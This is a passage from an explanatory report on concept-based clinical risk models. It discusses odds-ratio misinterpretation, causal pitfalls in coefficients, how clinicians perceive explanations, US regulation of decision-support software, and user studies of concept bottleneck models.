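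The mistake gets worse when a doctor combines several answers. Multiplying a starting risk of 10% by a combined odds ratio of 7.1 gives 71%, but the correct risk is 44%. At a starting risk of 20%, the same mistake gives 142%, which is obviously wrong. The mistake also exaggerates the benefit of protective concepts. Minimally invasive surgery roughly halves the odds, so a doctor might expect it to reduce a risk of 64% to about 31%, but the model gives 46%.

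Researchers sometimes misread odds ratios as risk ratios in published papers. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review that found this error in 26% of 151 obstetrics and gynecology studies. It also cites a figure of 23.2% for obesity research. The two ratios can differ widely. In a trial of subsidized malaria tests described in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, the subsidy had an odds ratio of 2.7 for getting tested but a risk ratio of only 1.45. These ratios imply that about 51% of people got tested without the subsidy and 74% with it.

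Doctors in training also find odds ratios much harder to interpret than risk ratios (relative risks). *Medicine Residents' Understanding of the Biostatistics and Results in the Medical Literature* (Windish, Huot and Green, 2007) reports a multiple-choice test of 277 internal medicine residents in Connecticut. About 82% correctly interpreted a risk ratio, 39% a simple odds ratio, and 37% an odds ratio from a regression with several variables, the kind a concept-based model produces. Residents who had finished medical school longer ago scored lower on the test overall.

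The residents answered questions about research results, not a risk model, and their training may differ from that of today's doctors. But other groups have struggled with similar tests. *Performance of Orthopaedic Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons on a Biostatistical Knowledge Examination* also found that relative risk was among the easier topics. In *Understanding of Statistical Terms Routinely Used in Meta-Analyses*, an international survey, the researchers surveyed got 48% of the questions about effect estimates wrong.

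### Size and importance

Active infection has a coefficient of 0.72 and obesity 0.39, so a doctor comparing a patient who has an infection with one who is obese is right to treat infection as nearly twice as important. But across the whole group, the two concepts separate patients about equally well, because only 7% had an infection, whereas 32% were obese.

One way to measure this is to multiply the size of the coefficient by √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of patients with a yes for that concept. The result is the standard deviation of what the concept adds to the log-odds. It is 0.18 for both infection and obesity, 0.35 for kidney disease and 0.45 for major surgery, so major surgery ranks above the concept with the largest coefficient. The shares come from a sample in which half the patients had the injury, so a hospital should recalculate them for its own patients.

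A concept can also have a large odds ratio and still be absent in most cases. In the invented hospital, kidney disease has an odds ratio of 2.85, but only 150 of the 800 injured patients have it. A score based on kidney disease alone would have an AUC of about 0.56. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* makes the same point about genetic markers, which can have large, well-replicated odds ratios but predict poorly who will get a disease.

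Small differences between coefficients may also be due to chance. The preprint gives margins of error for how common each concept is, but not for the coefficients. With 1,600 patients, a rough calculation puts the margin for kidney disease at 0.3 or more in either direction, which is too wide to tell whether its coefficient is larger than those for major surgery or a fast heartbeat. HACHI also fits its models with lasso, which pulls coefficients towards zero to limit the influence of chance patterns. Extraction errors can shrink them further.

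A coefficient also depends on the wording of the question. The obesity question gives "high BMI or overweight status" as examples, so its coefficient of 0.39 is an average over people who are slightly overweight and people with severe obesity. A doctor thinking only of severe obesity may find the number surprisingly low.

### Coefficients mistaken for causes

The coefficient of −0.74 for minimally invasive surgery means that the model predicts about half the odds of kidney injury for patients who have it, compared with open-surgery patients whose other answers are the same. Switching a patient from open to minimally invasive surgery may not halve the odds, because surgeons may choose open surgery for patients with more complicated disease, who would have more injuries after either operation. The model's other questions account for only some of these differences. As with asthma and pneumonia,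 a coefficient that is useful for prediction can mislead clinicians who use it to choose a treatment.

Even if the model covered every relevant difference, its coefficients would not all have the same meaning. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named this problem after the second table in many medical papers, which lists adjusted odds ratios for everything in a regression. They use the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. The model also includes smoking and age, because in their example both affect the chance of HIV infection and the chance of stroke. The three coefficients then measure different things:

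- The HIV coefficient measures the whole effect of HIV on stroke.
- The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect that smoking has by making HIV infection more likely.
- The age coefficient leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

Hypertension in the kidney model is a similar case, because high blood pressure can cause chronic kidney disease over many years. The hypertension coefficient of 0.31 comes from comparing patients with the same answer about kidney disease, so it excludes any harm that hypertension did by causing that disease. A doctor who took 0.31 as the whole effect would underestimate the importance of blood pressure.

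Unmeasured factors make coefficients harder to interpret. Suppose poverty makes people more likely to smoke and also raises their risk of stroke in other ways, but the study didn't measure poverty. The smoking coefficient will include some of poverty's effect on stroke. Westreich and Greenland show that the age coefficient can also mislead. If older people are more likely to smoke, a young smoker is more likely to be poor than an old one, because age is a weaker explanation for the young person's smoking. Comparing smokers of different ages therefore also compares people with different levels of poverty. The HIV coefficient is still correct in this example, because poverty affects HIV only through smoking.

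Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the coefficient that the study was designed to estimate, or fitting a separate model for each factor. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says the other coefficients are "not worth reporting". That advice is hard to apply to concept-based models, because clinicians need every coefficient to calculate a risk or check the model. A hospital can publish them all as long as it labels them as weights for prediction. To find out whether keyhole surgery protects the kidneys, it needs a separate study designed to answer that question.

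### Building causes into the model

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the model's structure match cause and effect. Its example is a lung cancer model that uses both "smoker" and "cough". An ordinary concept-based model lists the two side by side, so a reader might think treating the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

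The method arranges the concepts in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A program first searches the data for links and leaves an arrow's direction open when the data don't determine it. A language model with access to scientific documents then chooses the direction or removes the link. The program queries the language model ten times about each uncertain link and uses the most common answer. The finished model calculates each concept from its direct causes, so correcting "smoker" also updates "bronchitis" and anything that bronchitis affects.

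The researchers tested the diagrams on simulated data with known causes. For a small network about lung disease with eight true links, the program made three mistakes using the data alone and one with the language model's help. For a larger network about patient monitoring with 46 links, it made 13 mistakes without the language model and ten with it. Accuracy didn't fall much, and on chest X-rays the causal model identified collapsed lungs with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for an opaque network and 76.6% for an ordinary concept model with a weighted sum.

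This is only a partial remedy for clinical scores. Ten wrong links could include the one a doctor cares about, and the method doesn't account for hidden common causes, such as a surgeon's unrecorded reason for choosing open surgery. De Felice and colleagues say they don't claim to find the true causal formulas.

The model is also harder to read because a neural network sets new weights for every patient, so there is no single list of coefficients for a committee to approve. Unnamed numbers computed from the raw input help determine those weights, so information outside the named concepts can affect the score. A hospital could get some of the model's benefit by having clinicians draw a causal diagram and displaying it next to an ordinary weighted sum.

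### Effects of the other concepts

A coefficient compares patients who give the same answers to all the other questions, so it can change when the list changes. Imagine a head-injury model with two concepts, loss of consciousness and altered mental state, each of which triples the odds of a brain injury. The two often occur together:

| Loss of consciousness | Altered mental state | Children | Risk |
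|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 700 | 5% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 14% |
| No | Yes | 50 | 14% |
| Yes | Yes | 150 | 32% |

If the team drops the question about mental state, children who lost consciousness have an average risk of 24.7%, and the others 5.6%. The odds ratio for loss of consciousness rises from 3 to about 5.6, although the children are the same, because it now also reflects the risk associated with mental state.

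The real head-injury model shows how large these changes can be:

| Round | Coefficient for loss of consciousness | Odds ratio | Altered mental state also in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 15 | No |
| 2 | 3.46 | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.34 | 77 | No |
| 4 | 1.58 | 5 | Yes |

Between rounds 2 and 3, the wording of the question stayed the same, and Feng and colleagues report no change to the patients. Altered mental state and three other concepts dropped off the list, and the coefficient for loss of consciousness rose from 3.46 to 4.34. This fits the invented example, although HACHI's random splitting of the data could also account for some of the difference.

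Three things changed before round 4. The team gave the two campuses equal weight, the program chose different companion concepts, and the wording of the question changed from "loss of consciousness" to "unconsciousness". A note saying that a child blacked out for a moment might get a yes to the old question and a no to the new one. These results don't show how much of the fall to 1.58 came from each change.

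The overall AUC barely changed between rounds 3 and 4, so two models can rank patients about equally well while giving loss of consciousness very different odds ratios. A doctor shouldn't take either odds ratio as a medical fact about the symptom.

### Requiring the expected sign

In round 2, one question was whether the child had a normal coma score and was at least two years old. Its coefficient was +1.50, so a yes multiplied the predicted odds of a brain injury by about 4.5. The team reasonably objected, because a normal score should be reassuring.

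Several things could explain this coefficient. A "no" could mean that the score was abnormal, that the child was under two, or that the note didn't give a score. As in round 1, missing scores may reflect a doctor's lack of concern, which would make the "no" group look safe. The question also combines the score with age, so the coefficient could partly reflect age. Because loss of consciousness and altered mental state were already in the model, the coefficient compares only children with the same answers to those questions.

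For round 3, the team set the program to accept a new question only if its coefficient had the sign the language model predicted from medical knowledge. If the signs differed, the program rejected the question and looked for another, rather than changing the coefficient's sign.

This removed the odd result without lowering the AUC. At thresholds that detected about 91% of injuries, the share of uninjured children whom the model correctly cleared rose from 62% to 75%, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. A sign rule is especially useful in small samples, where a weak concept can easily get the wrong sign by chance. It might also have caught a strange result in the first kidney model, where low hematocrit (a marker of anemia) had a coefficient of −1.01 and so appeared to protect the kidneys. Doctors usually consider anemia a risk factor for kidney injury, but Feng and colleagues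 don't comment on the negative sign.

However, an unexpected sign can be correct once other concepts are in the model. Suppose that 300 patients take medicine for hypertension and have a 20% risk of an outcome. Another 100 have untreated hypertension and a 30% risk, and 600 have normal blood pressure and a 5% risk. Patients on the medicine have a higher risk than the other 700 patients (20% against 8.6%), so a language model might predict a positive coefficient. But among patients with hypertension, those on the medicine have the lower risk. If hypertension is already in the model, the medicine should have a negative coefficient, and the rule would reject a useful question.

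The rule can also hide a fault in the data. For example, if a program had silently rejected asthma in the pneumonia project, researchers might never have asked why asthma appeared to lower the risk.

A concept can have the right sign and still be unsound. The brain-bleed question that exposed the leak in round 1 had a positive coefficient, as a doctor would expect, so checking its sign would not have caught the problem. After the team introduced the rule, loss of consciousness reached its highest coefficient, and the model still did poorly at one campus.

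It would be safer to use the rule to flag questions for review than to reject them automatically. The program could show clinicians each flagged question, with its coefficient and some of the notes behind it. The clinicians could then decide whether the coefficient's sign reflects chance, the way doctors write notes, a real effect or a fault in the data.

### Visible weights and missed errors

In three of the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people who could see a model's weights noticed fewer of its mistakes than people who could not. The 3,800 participants were lay people in the United States who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but only some saw the weights.

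The important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. On ordinary apartments, people were better at predicting the output of a visible model with two inputs than that of a hidden model with eight, but they followed it no more closely.

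The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms essentially removed the difference. The first two experiments also suggest that too much detail is a problem, since people who saw all eight weights, two fewer than the kidney model has, made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

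Ghassemi's 2020 talk probably referred to this research. The research is weaker evidence about clinicians, who know far more about their patients than most people know about Manhattan apartments. But a weighted sum can be wrong in the same way in medicine. A patient whose heart rate is 104 because of nerves gets the same 0.88 as one whose heart rate is 104 because of blood loss. A doctor busy checking the addition might not ask whether the answer means the same thing for both patients.

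The experiments don't undermine the case for letting a committee study the weights in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their unusual apartments by noticing the model's large weight on bathrooms. They suggest showing everyday users the weights only on request.

### What to show beside a coefficient

Many clinical scores avoid odds by converting coefficients to points. Dividing the kidney coefficients by 0.35 and rounding gives three points each for kidney disease, major surgery and a fast heartbeat, two each for infection and heart failure, one each for the next four concepts, and minus two for minimally invasive surgery. A table can then give the risk for each total. Rounding makes the score a little less accurate. Kidney disease and major surgery add up to six points, which would raise a 3% risk to 20%, compared with 18% using the unrounded coefficients. Points are easy to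 add, but six points don't mean twice the risk of three, and people can mistake points for causes as easily as they can coefficients.

A nomogram is a chart for working out a patient's risk by hand. The doctor finds the points for each answer on one set of scales, adds them up and reads the risk from another scale. *A generic nomogram for multinomial prediction models* says these charts help people see how a model works but are too laborious and imprecise for routine use, for which it suggests an electronic calculator. *simpleNomo*, which describes software for drawing nomograms, uses a questionnaire given to 31 volunteers to compare the risks people read from a chart with the risks the model calculates. Hospitals could test any display this way, preferably with more people.

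The most useful thing to show beside a coefficient on a screen is probably the patient's own risk under each answer. For the invented patient who started at 3%, the entry could read: "Chronic kidney disease: yes. Risk 18%. If this answer is wrong, risk 7%." This avoids odds ratios. The phrase "if this answer is wrong" also prompts the doctor to check the record, whereas "without kidney disease" could suggest that treatment would lower the risk to 7%.

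Each concept's entry should give the full question and specify whether "no" means that the note ruled the condition out or didn't mention it. It should also show how often the answer is "yes" at the hospital and list any closely related concepts in the model, such as hypertension for kidney disease. A short label can state that the weight is for prediction and doesn't estimate the benefit of treatment.

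Uncertainty is harder to display. In the test by Windish and colleagues, only 12% of residents correctly answered the question on confidence intervals and statistical significance, so printing an interval beside each coefficient may not help much. In *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error*, Dutch and Norwegian clinicians judged probabilities somewhat more accurately from a quantile dot plot, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the possible values. They needed very little instruction to use it.

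If a patient's combination of answers was rare in the training data, the screen should show this before it shows any weights.

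## What clinicians say they prefer, and what they use

Clinicians may want to see a model's concepts and weights even if they sometimes misread them. Researchers have studied this by having clinicians rate a model's contents and by asking them what they want from a tool and which tools they use. The answers can differ because a doctor may find a question sensible without wanting the score that includes it, or want a score that the hospital never installs.

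### Ratings of a heart failure model

The BC-LLM paper comes closest to testing what clinicians think of a concept-based model. A hospital's data science team had a model that predicted readmission in heart failure patients from laboratory results and charted measurements, with an AUC of 0.60, and wanted to know whether the notes contained anything else useful. Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to find four concepts in two parts of each discharge summary, the history before admission and the summary of the stay. The new model combined each patient's answers on these four concepts with the old model's prediction, so one of its five inputs was a risk score.

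They trained the new model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others. The AUC rose to 0.64, but its 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.70 includes the old model's 0.60. The paper doesn't give an interval for the difference between the two models, which would be more informative. Three simpler ways of using the notes had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59, no better than the original model. The paper says BC-LLM also beat these methods on the Brier score, but it tied with one of them at 0.14.

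The search gave each concept a probability of belonging in the model instead of choosing a single list of four. The probability was 76% for a history of drug use, 59% for a complex medical history, 41% for uncontrolled diabetes, and 29% for scheduled follow-up appointments. HACHI's reviewers later tried to eliminate vague questions like "complex medical history."

Four clinicians then rated about 25 features from BC-LLM, the other methods and the original model on how clinically relevant each was to determining a patient's readmission risk, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The researchers shuffled the features, hid which method produced each one, and reworded the original model's inputs as questions. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and those of every other method averaged 2.1 or less.

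The disguise was imperfect, because a clinician could easily have guessed that eight of the 23 questions printed in the paper came from the original model. Those eight are answered with a number or a laboratory result, such as the patient's weight or lactate dehydrogenase, and the rest with a yes or no. The clinicians also had instructions to use the full range of scores, so a 3 meant that a feature looked relevant compared with the others on the list.

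The clinicians rated relevance, although Feng and colleagues present the ratings as a test of interpretability. A doctor can understand what a patient's weight means and still rate it 1, or rate creatinine 3 without knowing how the model uses it.

Clinicians' comments after learning which concepts came from BC-LLM help explain why they liked them. They recognized many as known causes of readmission that are hard to find outside the notes. Substance dependence, for example, rarely appears in the structured part of the record. Some concepts were new to the data science team. Others suggested steps the hospital could take, such as ensuring patients had follow-up appointments or choosing medication schedules that are easier to follow. The clinicians found the original model's top features hard to interpret and impossible to act on.

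These are good reasons to like a list of concepts, but the study can't show that scheduling more appointments would prevent readmissions. The researchers also didn't ask the clinicians to choose between two working tools or to use either one while planning a discharge.

### What clinicians ask for

In surveys, most clinicians say they want explanations. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, surveyed 23 professionals who treated cancer patients with COVID-19, and 20 of them (87%) wanted to know which features contributed to a model's recommendation. This is close to the 88% of physicians who preferred explained output in the survey by Diprose and colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, more than 70% of the German anesthesiologists and internists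 surveyed fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace an algorithm's steps. Doctors may be especially wary of the software in that survey, which predicts what treatment an unconscious patient would want.

Clinicians may want explanations without benefiting from them. Wysocki and colleagues showed 23 participants ten invented patients, along with the output of CORONET, an opaque score used to recommend whether to admit a patient. For the first five patients, participants saw only the recommendation and the score. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes. Average satisfaction, trust and understanding did not change significantly. With the explanations, about a third of participants were more satisfied and about a quarter were less satisfied, while 22% felt more reassured and 35% felt less reassured. Everyone saw the explanations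 second, so boredom or practice could have affected the answers, and there were too few participants to rule out a modest benefit.

The same participants agreed even more widely that they wanted to know the model's uncertainty: all but one at least slightly agreed, and ten strongly agreed, the largest number for any question. The difference between wanting uncertainty and wanting contributing features wasn't statistically significant, so the survey doesn't establish which matters more. Both mattered significantly more to participants than the mathematics behind the model. A list of coefficients alone is therefore unlikely to satisfy clinicians, because it shows how a model reaches 18% but not whether the true risk could plausibly be 10% or 30%.

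Clinicians who had a warning system on their wards expressed somewhat different views. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight nurses and nine prescribers, including doctors, at two Massachusetts hospitals. The system, CONCERN, predicts deterioration from nurses' records, including how often they write notes and check vital signs, because nurses chart differently when a patient worries them. It marks each patient green, yellow or red, and clicking the color shows how much each of five categories of input contributed.

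None of the 17 asked for a measure of certainty or accuracy, but when the interviewer raised the idea, they said one would help. They judged accuracy mainly by whether the color matched their own impression of the patient. When the interviewer asked how they would decide whether CONCERN was accurate, some said they would want to understand it better. Others needed little detail because they treated the color as one more piece of information.

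Many clinicians wanted to know which single value had turned a patient yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues point out that machine-learning models often can't give such a simple explanation. A weighted sum can't always give one either, because it may take three values together to push a patient over the threshold.

A few nurses also said that, because they understood the inputs, they had changed their charting or would change it so that the color would match their concern. Doctors and nurses could do something similar with a concept-based model once they learned which phrases in a note produce a yes. The interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, so participants may have held back criticism, and most of them were early in their careers.

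In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care more directly about accuracy and explanations. They showed each person a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind the same prediction, and the lists differed. In one case, the vital sign that set off the alarm was at the top of only one list.

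The disagreement didn't bother the clinicians much, because they would examine the patient either way. Six of the 14 volunteered that they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation, and 12 said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust. Seven wanted short, optional explanations. However, the researchers had chosen only cases with correct predictions, so nobody needed an explanation to catch a mistake. Catching mistakes is the main reason Rudin and Caruana give for readable models.

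Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it work. This is plausible, but the clinicians were predicting their own reactions in a single interview. Even if the conclusion is right, a hospital committee still needs to inspect a model before anyone has experience with it.

Only one of these sources compared a readable format with others. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, the specialists who run heart-lung machines preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or an example of what would have changed the advice. One said the tree "allows me to construct my own decision making as well". The trees accompanied simulated AI recommendations, so the specialists were choosing a way to explain advice, not a simpler model.

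What clinicians say about explanations may not match their behavior. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

In a discrete choice experiment, participants have to trade explanations off against other features, whereas a survey question can let them ask for explanations without giving anything up. Participants choose between hypothetical tools that differ in, for example, accuracy, explanation and time saved, then repeat the exercise with new combinations. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much participants value each feature, usually with a model related to logistic regression.

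They often report a feature's importance as a percentage. They take the difference in value between its best and worst options and divide it by the sum of those differences for all the features. The result depends heavily on which options the researchers offer. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.1 units of value to a doctor, an explanation is worth 0.6, and saving five minutes is worth 0.4:

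| Feature | Importance if accuracy ranges from 80% to 95% | Importance if accuracy ranges from 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 33% |
| Explanation | 24% | 40% |
| Time saved | 16% | 27% |

Accuracy ranks first in one experiment and second in the other, although the doctor's preferences are the same in both. The doctor would give up to six percentage points of accuracy for an explanation in either experiment. A hospital choosing between a concept-based model and an opaque one would learn more from how much accuracy the doctor would trade for an explanation than from the ranking.

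In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a survey of the Danish public, the most important feature of an AI system was whether a physician stayed responsible for the decision. That feature had an importance of 46.8%, compared with 27.3% for explanation and only 6.6% for performance. But none of the hypothetical systems performed worse than a physician, and the researchers acknowledge that including a worse one would probably have changed the result.

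Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies of this kind, seven of which included health professionals. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 situations that the studies covered, most of them involving patients or the public. The results for professionals were more mixed:

| Participants | Tool | Was explainability one of the features? | Most important feature |
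|---|---|---|---|
| 91 US primary care providers | Breast cancer screening | Yes | Effectiveness |
| 66 US radiologists | Breast cancer diagnosis | Yes | Effectiveness |
| The same 66 radiologists | Breast cancer screening | No | Effectiveness |
| 82 Australian radiation oncology professionals | Treatment | Yes | Effectiveness |
| 362 clinicians in Ghana | Decision-support app | No | Interaction |
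| 109 Dutch trauma surgeons | Decision-support app | No | Presentation format |
| 39 medical staff and 318 residents in China | Eye screening | No | Interaction |
| 114 German radiologists | Decision support | No | Response time |

Effectiveness mattered most to professionals in all three experiments that let them trade it against explainability. This is the best evidence here that clinicians put accuracy ahead of explanation when they have to choose. But it doesn't show how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, and the importance of each feature depended on the options offered. Explainability was never the least important feature, so the professionals may still have valued it.

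The review also uses a single category for explainability, so it doesn't distinguish a readable model from an opaque one with an added explanation. Its coding isn't always reliable either. For example, it lists interaction as the least important feature for the German radiologists, but von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, offered them five features (provider, application, effect on quality, time savings and price), none of which is clearly about interaction.

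Patients may be more willing than doctors to give up explanations. The citizens' juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* favored accuracy over explainability in health care. The researchers suggest that patients already rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't fully follow, while doctors are often accountable for the decision and may have to explain it to the patient. The three experiments with professionals suggest that being accountable doesn't necessarily lead them to put explanation ahead of accuracy.

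### Why short scores spread

If clinicians care most about accuracy, the popularity of simple scores needs another explanation. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 clinicians. Eleven had used decision-support tools, none of them driven by AI, and the other three worked with paper charts. Crude rule-based scores were still prevalent. In the survey by Wysocki and colleagues, 83% of participants used online calculators and 65% used scoring systems.

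One reason is that a short score takes little effort to adopt. A doctor who has read about PECARN can use it on the next patient without buying software, connecting it to the hospital's records or waiting for committee approval. One of the Australian doctors said that clinicians actually use the tools that "require the least amount of effort".

Familiarity also helps older scores. Schwartz and colleagues note that nurses are used to tools such as the Morse scale for fall risk, where they enter their own assessments and see how these produce a score. CONCERN uses what nurses have already written, and they found it harder to connect this to the result. Older scores have also had more time to become part of training and guidelines, and researchers elsewhere can test a published formula without the owner's permission.

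Readability is therefore only one of several advantages of short scores, and the others could account for much of their popularity. The use of online calculators fits this view, because a doctor can use one for years without looking at the weights. Knowing that the formula is public may still reassure the doctor, but the surveys don't measure that.

Epic's first sepsis score spread to hundreds of hospitals even though its users couldn't see the formula. It came with software the hospitals already had and required no extra data entry. A hospital's decision to turn on a score doesn't show that its clinicians like it or act on it. To isolate the effect of readability, researchers would have to put a readable score and an opaque one in the same software, with the same accuracy and the same amount of work, and record which one clinicians consult.

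The new concept-based models lack some of the advantages of a bedside rule. If a language model answers HACHI's ten kidney questions, the hospital needs software, access to the notes and someone to maintain both. Having an anesthesiologist answer them requires much less technology, but it gives the anesthesiologist another form to fill in. PECARN's popularity is therefore weak evidence that clinicians would adopt a model that reads their notes.

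### Legal reasons to prefer a readable score

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate a risk score as a medical device, depending partly on whether clinicians can check how the score was reached. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version, dated January 29, replaced one issued on January 6, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

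The FDA regulates clinical decision-support software as a device unless it meets four criteria, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The fourth, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software must be meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

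A short list of concepts should make the fourth criterion easier to meet, because a clinician can compare each answer with the patient's chart. But the criterion doesn't require a weighted sum. According to the National Law Review, a tool that meets it explains its inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language, and includes information about the individual patient. A vendor could disclose much of this for an opaque score too.

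Readability may also not be enough to exempt software from regulation as a device if the decision is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions may not give a professional the chance to review its basis. The guidance doesn't make clear which decisions are time-critical. A readable sepsis alert could therefore count as a device, while a readmission model that staff consult over several days of discharge planning would be more likely to be exempt.

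Another change in 2026 makes the exemption easier to get. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of recommendations. Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA now won't enforce device requirements just because software gives a single recommendation, if it is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. Opaque scores can also be legal as regulated devices, like the FDA-authorized sepsis tool that Watson and colleagues studied. So the law gives developers a reason to make a score easy to check, but it doesn't require hospitals to choose readable ones.

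The separate US requirement to disclose facts about predictive tools is about to end. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), those facts include the uses a tool is unsuitable for and whether it draws on certain demographic or social information. Users must be able to open a plain-language description from within the software. According to Nonalgorithmic, developers also had to apply risk management to these tools, a duty the new rule removes along with the disclosures.

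ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria for record software, but its final rule removes 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule as significantly scaled back. The rule still removes the AI disclosure requirement, which applies until the rule takes effect, in late December 2026 at the earliest.

After that, hospitals that want these facts may have to ask for them in their contracts. A published list of concepts and coefficients could replace only part of what the rule required. It would still show which concepts a model uses and how it weights them, but not which patients' data the model was trained on or how well it performs on other patients.

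Researchers disagree about whether European law requires explanations. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* says that under the European Union's AI Act, any AI system in clinical practice will have to explain its reasoning to users. Schwartz and colleagues make a similar claim about the EU's earlier data protection law. But Blackman and Veerapen treat the question as unsettled and note that some of the literature describes explanation as a legal right and some only as good practice. Even a firm legal duty to explain wouldn't necessarily favor models built from readable concepts, since a vendor might try to meet it with SHAP values.

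Liability gives doctors a more personal reason to care about readable concepts. Blackman and Veerapen describe the dispute as partly about whether a decision's value lies in its process or its result. If a court looks at the process, a doctor using a concept-based score can document, for example, which answers they checked against the chart and which they corrected. But the score could also make it harder to defend a doctor who saw a wrong answer on the screen and didn't correct it.

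## Do clinicians decide better with concept-based models?

Few researchers have tested whether concepts help people make better decisions, and most of the people they tested were not clinicians. Such a test requires giving people cases with known answers and comparing how often they are right with and without the concepts. Asking clinicians whether they approve of the concepts is not enough, because they can approve, as those who rated BC-LLM's concepts did, and still make the same decisions without them.

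### Dermatologists and a skin model

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of either a melanoma or a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless skin growth. For each photograph, a model scored 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", from 0 to 1 and used the scores to predict whether the growth was malignant. It was right on seven of the ten. Participants could change any concept's score with a slider and watch the prediction update.

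Seven of the doctors together made 93 changes to the concepts. They got 55 of their 70 diagnoses right (78.6%), and the five who changed nothing got 39 of 50 right (78.0%). The changes generally made the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis.

An invented example with a weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the model classifies a growth as malignant when the predicted risk is above 50%. For one melanoma the sum is −1.5, a risk of 18%, partly because the model missed a worrying feature with a coefficient of 0.8. If a doctor corrects this, the predicted risk rises to 33%, but the diagnosis is still wrong. For another melanoma the sum is 0.3, a risk of 57%, but only because the model missed a reassuring feature with a coefficient of −0.8. Correcting this error lowers the predicted risk to 38%, so the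 model no longer classifies the melanoma as malignant.

The real model was harder to follow than this because it used a small neural network instead of a weighted sum to combine the concepts. Furby and colleagues suspect that the doctors changed the concepts they considered important while the model relied on others. Also, nearly half the changes were not clearly corrections. In 45 cases the doctor set a slider to a middling value or changed the same concept more than once, perhaps to see how the model would respond.

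The doctors' final diagnosis matched the model's on 82% of the photographs where they left the concepts unchanged, but matched its original diagnosis on only 66% of those where they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that correcting concepts protects doctors from trusting the model too much. But doctors who already disagree with the model have more reason to change a concept, so the disagreement may have prompted the corrections.

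The study can't show whether the model helped anyone, because every doctor saw both its diagnosis and its concepts. The doctors scored 78%, compared with 70% for the model, but they might have done just as well without it. With 12 participants, the study could have missed even a large benefit from correction.

The same team had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model's advice. People who could see the model's concepts, such as the value of their hand, chose the best move more often than those who saw only the advice. People who corrected concepts weren't significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

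### Sparrows and emails

A much larger experiment included the comparison groups that the dermatology study lacked. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) recruited 705 lay people online. Of these, 363 decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and received no feedback on their own accuracy during the task.

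The model used six yes-or-no concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can correct | 83% | 83% |

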